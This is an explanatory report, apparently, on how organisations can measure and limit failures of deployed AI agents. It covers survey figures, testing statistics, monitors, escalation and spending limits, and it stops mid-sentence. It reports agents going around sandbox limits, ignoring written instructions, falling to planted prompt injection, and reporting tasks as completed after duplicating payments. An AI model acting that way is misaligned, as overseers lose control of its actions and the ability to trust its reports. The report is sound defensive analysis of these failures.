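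Some press coverage misreported these figures. The 29% is a share of all respondents, because the two parts of the 65% only add up that way. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports it as a share of the companies that had seen an agent act out of scope, which would be only 19% of all respondents. The figure of about 30% for paused or discontinued pilots is also a share of respondents, because, according to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that didn't reach production. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports it as a share of agent pilots.

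*Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in 10 countries by Sinch, which sells communications software. About 74% said their organisation had ever had to withdraw or switch off a live agent because of a "governance failure". This figure counts a brief shutdown the same as a permanent one. "Governance failure" is also a broad term. About a sixth of respondents gave lack of auditability as the reason, which could apply to an agent that made no mistakes.

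The 74% also applies only to organisations that had deployed an agent. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of the sample had done so, which means about 46% of all respondents reported a rollback. The University of Georgia's headline, *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, omits this condition.

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 53% of UK respondents had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% globally.

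The UK sample may be small, since an earlier Dataiku survey included only 75 UK officers out of 600, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the new survey had about as many, its margin of error for the UK would be around 11 percentage points. That is too small to explain the whole gap with the global figure, but other evidence makes it doubtful that British agents are unusually bad. The regional edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) calls the UK the "most stable market" in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with 38% reporting no rollbacks. The surveys covered different people and events, so both results could be right.

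| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence Security | 202 IT and security decision-makers | An agent acting outside its scope or access | 65% |
| Sinch | Sinch | Organisations with a live agent, from a sample of 2,527 | A customer-facing agent ever rolled back or shut down over governance | 74% |
| Harris Poll | Dataiku | 685 chief information officers | A policy breach that affected the business or customers | 31%, and 53% in the UK |

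Other surveys asked vaguer questions and got even higher figures. Economist Enterprise (2026), with support from the security company Rubrik, reports that 98% of organisations had experienced a "disruptive agent-related incident". In research by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their permissions. Much of the range from 31% to 98% comes from differences in what each survey counted as an incident, so it should not be read as uncertainty about one quantity.

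Gartner, a research and advisory company, is often cited alongside these surveys, but its best-known figures are forecasts. Sinch, for example, cites Gartner's prediction that companies would abandon half of all generative AI projects after a proof of concept. The prediction covers generative AI projects in general, not just agents, and a company might abandon a project that works because it costs too much.

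### Why better governance could raise rollbacks

Sinch's oddest result is that 81% of organisations with fully mature guardrails, by their own description, had rolled back an agent, compared with 74% overall. This seems to suggest that governance doesn't work. Sinch's preferred explanation is that these companies notice failures that others miss:

reported rate = true rate × share of failures noticed and acted on

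Suppose 95% of companies with weak governance have had a serious failure, and 78% of those notice it and shut the agent down. Companies with weak governance would then report a rollback rate of 74%. Suppose also that good governance reduces the failure rate to 85% but raises the share that notice and shut the agent down to 95%. Companies with good governance would report a rollback rate of 81%, even though fewer of them had failures.

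Some evidence supports this explanation. In Sinch's survey, 77% of technical leaders reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders, and technical leaders are probably closer to the problem. In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over the previous 30 days, so some of the companies that reported no out-of-scope actions presumably had no way of knowing.

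Companies with mature governance may also have more agents. If each agent has an independent 30% chance of being rolled back at some point, a company with four agents has a 76% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with five has an 83% chance. One extra agent would be enough to explain Sinch's gap. Sinch also found that financial services organisations with more mature guardrails were further along in deployment.

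Companies could also have improved their guardrails after a rollback, since leaking customer data gives them a good reason to do so. And a careful company may shut down an agent over a problem that a careless one would tolerate, in which case the rollback is a sign that its controls are working. Sinch's survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it asked about maturity and past rollbacks at the same time and let companies rate themselves.

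Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, has drawn two different conclusions from the result. In the University of Georgia article, he says that higher rollback rates reflect "better monitoring and control, not weaker performance". On Sinch's own site, he argues that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less, and he blames data, workflows and integrations instead. Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, also calls infrastructure "the actual story" on the site.

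The evidence for this is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. Satisfaction and confidence are both opinions, and Sinch also found that confident companies had just as many rollbacks as others, so the correlation doesn't show that better infrastructure prevents failures.

### Why nobody can read off a failure rate for novel cases

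To know how often agents fail on unfamiliar work, a company would need two counts:

failure rate on novel cases = failures on novel cases / all novel cases

Published incidents provide part of the first count and none of the second. They are also subject to reporting bias, because somebody has to notice the failure and be willing to talk about it. Lemkin had an audience and posted screenshots, but if the contract agent renewed with a failing supplier, the loss would probably appear in the accounts as a bad debt, and nobody outside the company would hear that an agent was involved.

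The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a series of disclosures in July and August 2026 about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and encouraged other developers to do the same. Several incidents therefore became public within weeks of each other but may have happened further apart. One of Anthropic's had gone undetected for months.

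Anthropic's usage records cover almost a million agent actions, but they don't show which situations were novel or whether the agent eventually succeeded. Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or part of a test. Interruptions aren't a good measure of failures, because 17% of them happened when Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% when the user already had enough help.

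The surveys count organisations that have had at least one incident, and that number depends heavily on how much the organisations use their agents. If every task carried the same small, independent risk of an out-of-scope action, EMA's 65% could result from a risk of about 1 in 950 per task at companies that had each run 1,000 tasks, or about 1 in 950,000 at companies that had each run a million. The 65% figure is therefore compatible with agents that differ a thousandfold in reliability.

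Even complete records would contain few novel cases, because companies mostly give agents familiar work. Almost 60% of the 500 enterprises surveyed by Infosys and HfS Research said their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks (Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026). This caution is sensible, but it means a low failure rate in today's records mainly reflects routine work. The contract agent handled renewals well for two years before its supplier failed, but none of those renewals involved an insolvency.

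## How an organisation can estimate the risk before widening use

Published incidents and surveys don't give a failure rate for novel cases, but a company can measure one for its own agent. It can choose the cases, decide beforehand which ones count as novel, and record every result. The estimate will be rough, but it only has to show which work the agent can take on and which should stay with people.

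### Defining the operating envelope

The company starts by writing down the operating envelope: the tasks, conditions and limits within which it has tested the agent and allows it to act. For the contract agent, the envelope might be:

- renewals worth up to $50,000 a year, on the company's standard terms
- suppliers with two years of delivery records and no missed deliveries in the last quarter
- supplier data less than a day old
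- at most 20 contracts in a batch
- the model and harness versions that the company tested

Each limit should match something the company has tested, and the harness should be able to check it. For example, "financially healthy suppliers" works as a limit only if the harness can look up a supplier's finances. Batch size is one of the limits because Summer Yue's email agent worked on a small inbox and failed on a large one.

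The next step is to sort decisions by novelty, severity and reversibility. Syed and colleagues sort whole deployments into four tiers, from easily verified work to work where failure does irreversible harm, and they put financial account management in the "significant but recoverable" tier. This is too coarse for the contract agent. It can probably recover a mistaken payment to a healthy supplier, but not the same payment to an insolvent one. Sorting individual decisions avoids the problem:

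| Decision | Novel | Cost of a mistake | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a stocked part | No | Low | Usually, for a day |
| Renew a large contract for two years | No | High | No |
| Draft a letter to a supplier with a new owner | Yes | Low | Until someone sends it |
| Pay a deposit to a supplier that has stopped delivering | Yes | High | No |

The deposit should start outside the envelope. The large renewal needs thorough testing even though the agent has seen many like it.

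### An invented example

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 5% of them are novel. It fails on 1% of familiar cases, at $200 per failure, and on 15% of novel cases, at $2,000 per failure. All of these figures are invented. The expected monthly loss is

9,500 × 1% × $200 + 500 × 15% × $2,000 = $19,000 + $150,000 = $169,000

If novel cases rise to 20% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 1.7% to 3.8%, which a manager might attribute to normal monthly variation. The expected loss rises from $169,000 to $616,000.

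The company could send some cases to human reviewers at $30 each. A review is worth paying for when the expected loss on the case is more than $30. The expected loss is $300 on a novel case and $2 on a familiar one, so ideally reviewers would see all the novel cases and no familiar ones. Suppose instead that they see 70% of novel cases and 10% of familiar ones, and never make mistakes. If 20% of cases are novel, the company then pays $66,000 a month for 2,200 reviews and loses $194,400 on the other cases, a total of about $260,000.

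That is much less than $616,000, but reviewing all 10,000 decisions would cost only $300,000. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | No review | Selective review | Review of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% novel cases, as above | $616,000 | $260,400 | $300,000 |
| Only 5% of cases are novel | $169,000 | $101,100 | $300,000 |
| The agent fails on 30% of novel cases | $1,216,000 | $440,400 | $300,000 |
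| Only 30% of novel cases reach reviewers | $616,000 | $476,400 | $300,000 |
| A novel failure costs $20,000 | $6,016,000 | $1,880,400 | $300,000 |
| Reviewers get 10% of novel and 0.5% of familiar cases wrong | $616,000 | $541,200 | $708,000 |

Selective review stops being the cheapest option once a failure on a novel case costs more than about $2,440. When reviewers are fallible, checking everything costs more than checking nothing. The best policy therefore depends on how often the agent fails on novel cases, what those failures cost, and how good the reviewers are. These are the figures a company is least likely to know, so its tests should focus on them.

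### Testing on past, altered and repeated cases

The cheapest test is to replay past decisions. The company gives the agent the records as they stood on the day of each decision and compares its choice with what staff did. The test has to hide everything that arrived later, or the agent may find the answer there. Even then, the company knows the outcome only of the option that staff chose. If staff bought castings from one foundry and the agent picks another, the company has no record of whether the other foundry's castings would have cracked.

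OpenAI has used past conversations to predict how new models will behave after release. AI Brief (2026) reports that its method, Deployment Simulation, drew on about 1.3 million conversations and had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a predicted rate of 1% could mean a true rate of about 0.7% or 1.5%. OpenAI also tried the method on 120,000 internal runs of coding agents, simulating their tool calls instead of carrying them out on live systems. The method is accurate enough for planning, but it estimates overall rates across a large body of traffic, so estimating a rate for insolvencies would require data from many past insolvencies.

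Tests can also miss failures that nobody has seen before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It then replayed a small set of the problem cases with new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that those they missed were all low in severity. Every company should build tests from its own incidents, although passing such tests is weak evidence about failures that haven't been seen yet.

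Because past cases include few novel ones, the company has to create some. AGNI, the program by Singh and colleagues, is one source of altered tests. Gupta's ReliabilityBench uses a simpler method, changing the request but not the correct final state. For example, a new version of a booking request might add irrelevant details or correct a date halfway through, but the same booking should exist at the end, so the company can keep its old answer key. In Gupta's test, changes like these cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The model is old, and each figure comes from 160 runs of only 20 tasks, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current agents.

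Gupta's list of faults also includes out-of-date data, which would be a good fault to test the contract agent with. Testers could give the agent a three-week-old supplier database and put an insolvency notice in its inbox.

The company should run each case several times, since one success can be luck, and read the records of the runs as well as the scores. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to check these records for cheating and to close loopholes in the tasks. For example, an agent could complete a negotiation task by copying last year's signed contract from a shared folder, which wouldn't show that it can negotiate.

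### The rule of three

Suppose the agent passes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The general version is called the rule of three:

95% upper bound after n runs without a failure ≈ 3 / n

A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

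The bound applies only to the conditions sampled. If the 300 runs were a random sample of the invented company's decisions, only about 15 would be novel when novel cases make up 5% of the total. Even if all 15 succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate for novel cases would be 18%, which doesn't rule out the 15% failure rate that causes most of the losses. To lower that bound to 1%, the company would have to test 300 novel cases without a failure.

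The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 cases ten times each is much weaker evidence than running 300 different cases, because an agent that passes a case once will probably pass it again. A common approximation is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between results on the same case. With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises to 5.5%. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that handle this more carefully, by separating the sources of variation in the scores and estimating how hard each test item is.

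Dependence between cases also affects losses after deployment. If the invented company's 500 novel cases a month are independent, the agent fails on about 75 of them, and in most months the company loses between $118,000 and $182,000. But the cases might all come from one event, such as a new tariff, so that the agent gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The company would then lose nothing in 85% of months and $1 million in the other 15%. The average monthly loss is $150,000 either way, but only the $1 million losses could bankrupt the company.

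Testing is impractical for very rare disasters. By the rule of three, a company would need 300,000 runs without a failure to show that a million-dollar mistake happens less than once in 100,000 decisions. US aviation rules, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model, aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours of testing to show. For losses this rare, it is more useful to ask what the worst single action could cost and whether the company could survive it.

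### Running the agent beside staff

In a trial beside staff, the agent receives live cases and records what it would do, but the harness blocks it from acting. Staff handle the same cases as usual. This tests the agent on current conditions, including any that the test designers didn't think of, and the only loss from its mistakes is the time spent reviewing them.

Staff should decide before they see the agent's answer, because it may influence them. When the two answers differ, a reviewer who doesn't know which came from the agent should judge both, since the staff may be wrong. Reviewers should also check some cases where the answers match, because the agent and the staff may have relied on the same outdated database.

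The trial also gives the company a human error rate. An agent that fails on 15% of novel cases may be an improvement if experienced buyers fail on 20%. In the last row of the earlier table, people make fewer mistakes than the agent, but having them check everything costs $92,000 a month more than letting the agent work unchecked. The comparison also has to account for how severe the mistakes are and for the chance that ten copies of an agent all make the same mistake, whereas ten buyers tend to make different ones.

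A trial beside staff is much better at testing single decisions than long tasks. If the agent proposes asking a second foundry for a quote and the buyer decides not to, the rest of the agent's plan goes untested. From then on, the agent sees only situations that the staff's decisions created. Ross and Bagnell found this problem in imitation learning. The trial can therefore miss errors that build up over many steps. A one-month trial also can't reveal that a foundry's castings crack after nine months.

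### Detecting unfamiliar cases

The invented example assumed that 70% of novel cases and only 10% of familiar ones would reach a reviewer. Unlike the 10%, the 70% is not easy to arrange.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a standard method to set the threshold. The company gives each of its past familiar cases a score for how unusual it looks, and picks the score that only 10% of them exceed. With M past cases, the chance of sending a new familiar case to a reviewer is then at most

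10% + 1 / (M + 1)

or 10.1% with 999 cases, provided new familiar cases resemble the old ones. The method guarantees nothing about how many novel cases will exceed the threshold.

How well a detector can pick out unfamiliar requests depends on how different they look from familiar ones. One common detector measures how far a request's internal representation in the model lies from those of familiar requests. When the familiar cases were film reviews and the unfamiliar ones were unrelated text, it could catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones while wrongly rejecting 0.5% of the familiar ones. When both were bank customers' questions and differed only in what the customer wanted, catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones meant rejecting 83% of the familiar ones. A detector that the researchers trained on examples of out-of-scope requests reduced this to 18%, but an organisation has no such examples for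 conditions it hasn't foreseen. The experiments used an old 7-billion-parameter model and tested single requests, not agents at work. Still, a renewal with an insolvent supplier looks almost exactly like any other renewal, so it is closer to the bank questions than to the film reviews.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on types of misbehaviour left out of the monitor's training, such as lying about a failed tool call. A safety classifier alone caught 39% of failures, and adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised this to 45%. That gain was larger than the gain from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters, so the added detectors are worth having, but the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures. The added detectors also flag harmless unfamiliar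 text, which reviewers must then spend time checking.

An agent's sequence of actions might reveal more than its input, but ordinary tools don't seem to analyse it well. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that standard anomaly detection is ineffective on agents' action sequences, and *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models have difficulty recognising abnormal runs. Both papers present specialised detectors that do better. The *TrajAD* detector was trained on good runs into which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors, and those errors may not resemble the mistakes agents make in an unfamiliar situation.

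The company could also rely on the agent to escalate, meaning to hand a case to a person instead of acting on it. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), two small Qwen3 models made the right decision on 91% of ordinary cases but missed 97% and 46% of the cases they should have escalated. They handled out-of-date information well, but their accuracy on conflicting information was only 0% and 12%. A company's agent would face this kind of conflict if the database listed a supplier as active but an email said it was insolvent. For another small model, Gemma-3-4B, a controller that adjusted the model's decisions afterwards cut missed escalations from 48% to 12%, but needless escalations rose from about 1% to 17%. Larger models may do much better, but a company should measure missed escalations directly, because the Qwen3 models missed many despite their high accuracy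 on ordinary cases.

Some monitors that watch an agent during a task have high published scores, but these are a misleading guide to how well a monitor would work as a backup. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and rates the second task as riskier gets a discrimination score of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, which is no better than chance.

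Monitors that had to predict failure early in a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on comparisons between runs of the same task. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's own confidence didn't consistently predict failure better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

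For the same computing budget, deciding beforehand which tasks deserved more effort worked better than stopping bad runs. This favours sorting cases before the agent starts. Simple rules based on the operating envelope, such as "any missed delivery in the last quarter", may work better than a general detector of unusual cases. These rules catch only the kinds of novelty that somebody listed, but the company can test them, and staff can understand why they received a case.

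### Watching for drift

All these measurements become outdated. Syed and colleagues recommend retesting at regular intervals and whenever the model, tools, company policy or surrounding conditions change significantly.

Tracking the share of novel cases can give an earlier warning than counting failures. Suppose the invented company has someone check 100 random decisions a month. If the share of novel cases rises from 5% to 20%, the expected number in the sample rises from 5 to 20, and an alarm set at ten novel cases would almost certainly go off. The expected number of failures rises only from 1.7 to 3.8, so an alarm set at four failures would miss the change nearly half the time. Some of those failures also wouldn't be visible for months.

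There is little official guidance on how to do this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists drift detection among the unsolved problems and reports finding no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Workshop participants also said it was unclear what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly. A company can at least decide that in advance. For example, it could decide that if ten cases in the sample are novel, the agent will go back to recommending renewals instead of signing them.

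Other NIST documents cover parts of the assessment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft practices for testing language models and agents, with comments due by March 2026, and NIST's April webinar slides list agent evaluation as ongoing research (NIST, 2026). A company still has to choose its own thresholds for novel cases.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used them, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes growing interest since 2024 in using them for advanced AI.

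For the contract agent, the main claim might be that it can renew standard contracts worth up to $50,000 without approval and lose less than $20,000 a month. The argument would be that the harness keeps the agent inside its envelope, that the agent rarely fails there, and that spending limits cap the losses when it does. The evidence would be test results, the trial alongside staff, and attempts to make the harness break its limits.

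The most useful part is the list of defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim. For example, the insolvency register might be updated only weekly, so the agent could renew a contract with a supplier that had been insolvent for six days. Listing this defeater gives the company a specific problem to fix or test, which an average success rate does not.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It concludes that the company could make the case for deployment once it had built certain controls and the evidence met its targets. This didn't establish that the agent was safe to deploy, but it was enough to decide whether to fund more work. A company considering wider use of an agent could ask for the same kind of assessment before committing itself.

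Safety cases suit AI systems less well than they suit aircraft. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, whereas an AI system's behaviour can change with its prompts and the software around it. A narrow operating envelope restores some of those boundaries, and an organisation can treat the case as expired when the model or harness changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as aviation's. A team that wants to launch an agent also has a conflict of interest when it writes the safety case, so someone else should look for reasons the case might be wrong.

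### Conditions that nobody can sample

The main weakness of this procedure is that a company can't sample conditions it doesn't know about. The 300 novel cases in its tests are novel to the agent, but somebody at the company thought of them. The next crisis may be something nobody thought of, and then the 15% failure rate is irrelevant. No amount of testing removes this problem. For example, the failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only when people started using it.

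But a company can limit its losses without knowing what will cause them:

largest direct loss = loss limit per day × days until someone notices

If the harness stops the contract agent from committing more than $5,000 a day, and a person reads the accounts every Friday, an unforeseen failure can cost up to about $35,000 in payments before anyone sees it. The company can calculate this without knowing the failure rate, but it needs to be sure that the limit works and that the person reading the accounts would recognise the problem.

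A spending limit wouldn't stop the agent from emailing confidential drawings to a competitor, or from failing to order a $40 part that keeps a production line running. The company has to find a separate limit for each kind of harm, including harm the agent causes by not acting.

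## Technical limits: permissions, reversible actions, checks and escalation

A $5,000 daily limit caps the contract agent's losses only if the harness or the bank enforces it. Putting the limit in the agent's instructions isn't enough, because a written instruction didn't stop Replit's agent. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox (a closed-off environment), but the long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 often kept trying and looked for ways around them.

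### Permissions and spending caps

A permission check compares each action with a set of rules before it happens. The rules might let the contract agent read every contract but pay only approved suppliers, and prevent it from changing a supplier's bank details. The last rule guards against fraud, because an agent can mistake text in an email for an instruction. In one test that Syed and colleagues cite, attackers who planted such text succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but the rule protects the money even when an attack fools the agent.

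Caps have to cover totals as well as single payments. Syed and colleagues give the example of a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. If each call cost $5, a limit of $100 per call would let the whole $50,000 through, while a daily limit of $500 would stop the loop after 100 calls.

These rules work every time if every action passes through them, but somebody has to think of each one. For example, a payment to an approved supplier that became insolvent yesterday breaks none of the rules above. Strict limits also block useful actions. The $5,000 cap would stop an $18,000 order that keeps the production line running, so the company needs someone who can lift the cap at short notice.

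### Test systems and previews

Separating test systems from live ones limits the damage from mistakes made during development, and would have protected Jason Lemkin's database. OpenAI now trains its models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But a test system never fully matches the live one, as Summer Yue found when her email agent moved from a small inbox to a large one.

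For live work, the harness can hold the agent's outgoing actions in a queue, check them together and then release them. Three orders for castings may each look normal but together total three times what the factory needs. If the check fails, the harness deletes the queue and there is nothing to undo. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of staging wherever an action can wait. Staging delays the agent's work, and some actions can't wait, such as accepting a price that expires in an hour.

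A preview also has to match what the agent finally does. Suppose a buyer approves an $18,000 order, but the agent then rewrites the request and changes the quantity, so the company places an order the buyer never approved. To prevent this, the harness should send exactly the request the buyer saw, and cancel the approval if the supplier's records change before it sends the request.

### Why a backup doesn't recall a payment

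Backups work well for things the company controls, such as a database, but restoring one doesn't reverse a bank payment. Suppose the harness saves the agent's memory at 9:00, the agent pays a $20,000 deposit at 9:05, and the system crashes at 9:10. The harness restores the 9:00 version, which contains no record of the payment, so the agent pays again. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated this kind of double payment.

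The company can prevent a duplicate payment by keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the memory that it restores. When the restarted agent tries to pay the deposit again, the harness finds the first payment in the log and returns the recorded result instead of contacting the bank.

The other remedy is a compensating action, such as asking for a refund. This can fail too, particularly if the supplier is insolvent. Even a refund leaves some loss, since the company was without the money for a while.

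### Why a retry can repeat a payment

Double payments can also happen without a crash. Suppose the agent sends the deposit and the bank's system doesn't reply in time. The agent can't determine whether the request never arrived, the payment went through but the reply was lost, or the bank is still processing it.

A careful agent that gets no reply to a payment request checks the list of payments before trying again. This works if the payment went through and only the reply was lost, because the payment is on the list. But if the bank is still processing the first request, the payment isn't on the list yet, so the agent pays again and both payments go through.

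In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services with faults like these, instructing them to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs when a reply was lost, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress. GPT-6 Astra did best on these delayed requests, repeating the action in 25% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 repeated it in 68%. These figures apply only to runs where Li introduced the fault, so they don't show how often real payments go wrong.

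Better reasoning can't completely solve this. Li proves that checking alone isn't enough unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. A delayed payment looks identical to a lost one until it appears, so any agent that would eventually resend a lost payment would also resend one that is delayed long enough.

Waiting works when delays are short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised the share of runs with no missing or repeated actions from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84% even with a one-hour wait.

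A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. The service carries out at most one request with each key. If the agent resends the deposit with the same key, the bank returns the original result instead of paying again. When Li made keys available for every action, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining repeats came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the second, for example by adding "-retry1". The harness should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries.

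Keys seem less effective in *UndoBench* (2026), where they reduced repeated actions only from 53% to 45%. The two tests use different tasks and faults, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Agents in *UndoBench* completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions but only 39% when faults occurred, which suggests that an ordinary success rate is a poor guide to how well agents recover. Keys also work only if the bank or supplier supports them, which a company can't always arrange.

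Anyone relying on the agent's own report would miss most double payments. Li found that in 90% of the runs where an agent had repeated an action, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Stopping an agent

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping research jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take time to update.

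For most companies, noticing the problem will take much longer than stopping the agent:

actions after something goes wrong = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If the contract agent places one order a minute and nobody notices a mistake for four hours, it places 240 wrong orders. If stopping it then takes 35 seconds, it places at most one more. The stopping time matters much more for a large system. A thousand agents that each act every ten seconds would take another 3,500 actions in 35 seconds. Stopping the model's output also doesn't cancel payments that the bank has already received.

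Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where stopping a job mostly just loses time. In a business, the same rule could let a fault in the stop system halt every order. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example if the agent has cancelled the old supply contract but not yet signed the new one. The company should decide in advance which steps the agent has to finish together and who takes over if it can't.

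Restarting carries risks too. In a write-up of one of its outages, OpenAI says a protective mechanism paused some scheduling operations while automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once, took several model servers out of service and disrupted access for about 30 minutes. A contract agent that restarts after three days might send every order it had queued, including ones that staff have since placed by hand. The company should clear or recheck the queue before letting the agent continue.

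### Escalation by confidence

A less drastic control is to let the agent act when its confidence is high and hand the case to a person when it is low. To set the threshold, the company tests the agent on cases with known answers and counts the errors at each level of confidence. Suppose it tests 1,000 familiar renewals and gets these results:

| Agent acts when its confidence is | Cases it handles itself | Wrong decisions | Error rate on those cases |
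|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| At least 80% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| At least 90% | 800 | 8 | 1.0% |
| At least 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

An agent's coverage is the share of cases it handles itself. Each increase in the threshold reduces coverage and prevents fewer errors per additional review. Staff prevent 20 errors by reviewing the first 80 cases, or one for every four reviews. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% requires 200 more reviews to prevent five errors, or one for every 40.

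Conformal methods set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. One version picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong decisions in the test + 1) / (test cases + 1) ≤ target

For a target of 1%, the company would choose the 90% threshold, because 9/1,001 is about 0.9%. The chance that the agent acts on a new case and gets it wrong is then at most 1% on average. This holds only if new cases resemble the test cases, and they no longer do when suppliers start going bankrupt.

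Suppose 50 of the next 1,000 cases involve insolvent suppliers. The database still lists them as active, so the agent reports at least 95% confidence on 45 of them and gets 18 of those wrong. With the 90% threshold, it makes about 26 wrong decisions overall, while the target allows ten. Raising the threshold to 95% prevents only about five of these errors and sends another 190 familiar cases to staff. The error rate on the cases the agent handles itself rises from 3.2% to 3.4%, because the higher threshold removes mostly correct decisions and none of the 18 mistakes about insolvent suppliers.

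Li's experiments show a similar pattern in real models. When the strongest models had no way to check whether an action had gone through, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs and repeated the action in 13%. When they could check, they usually did and trusted the result, and repeated the action in about 30% of runs. The agents recognised missing information much better than misleading information. An escalation rule based on the agent's own confidence probably has the same weakness.

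The quality of the confidence scores also determines how much review the company has to pay for. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark called READY in which the accuracy of two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of cases and the other 39.2%. A company that chose between them by accuracy alone could end up with about a third more review work. Another system, LEASH, passes uncertain steps to a stronger model instead of a person. This should be cheaper, but it won't help if both models rely on the same outdated database.

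### Voting and common-cause errors

Several agents can also check each other by voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, January 2026) proposes splitting work into small tasks, having several inexpensive models do each one, and choosing the most common answer. The name comes from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million.

If each of five voters is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

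10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

This is a large improvement from five cheap answers, which makes voting attractive for tasks such as reading an amount from an invoice. Patel and colleagues report that running five models in parallel takes about 47% longer than running one, and that their system costs 80% less than a single more expensive model.

But suppose that in 2% of cases all the voters rely on the same wrong assumption, such as an outdated supplier record. Their combined error rate is then

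2% + 98% × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

Adding voters barely helps. Even a thousand of them would be wrong about 2% of the time.

Patel and colleagues do consider shared errors, and give a formula for them:

error with voting ≤ (1 − ρ) × error if independent + ρ × p

where p is each voter's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They measured this correlation at 0.42 for the same model run repeatedly, 0.18 with more random variation in its answers, and 0.08 for models from different families. With p at 5%, their formula gives these upper limits:

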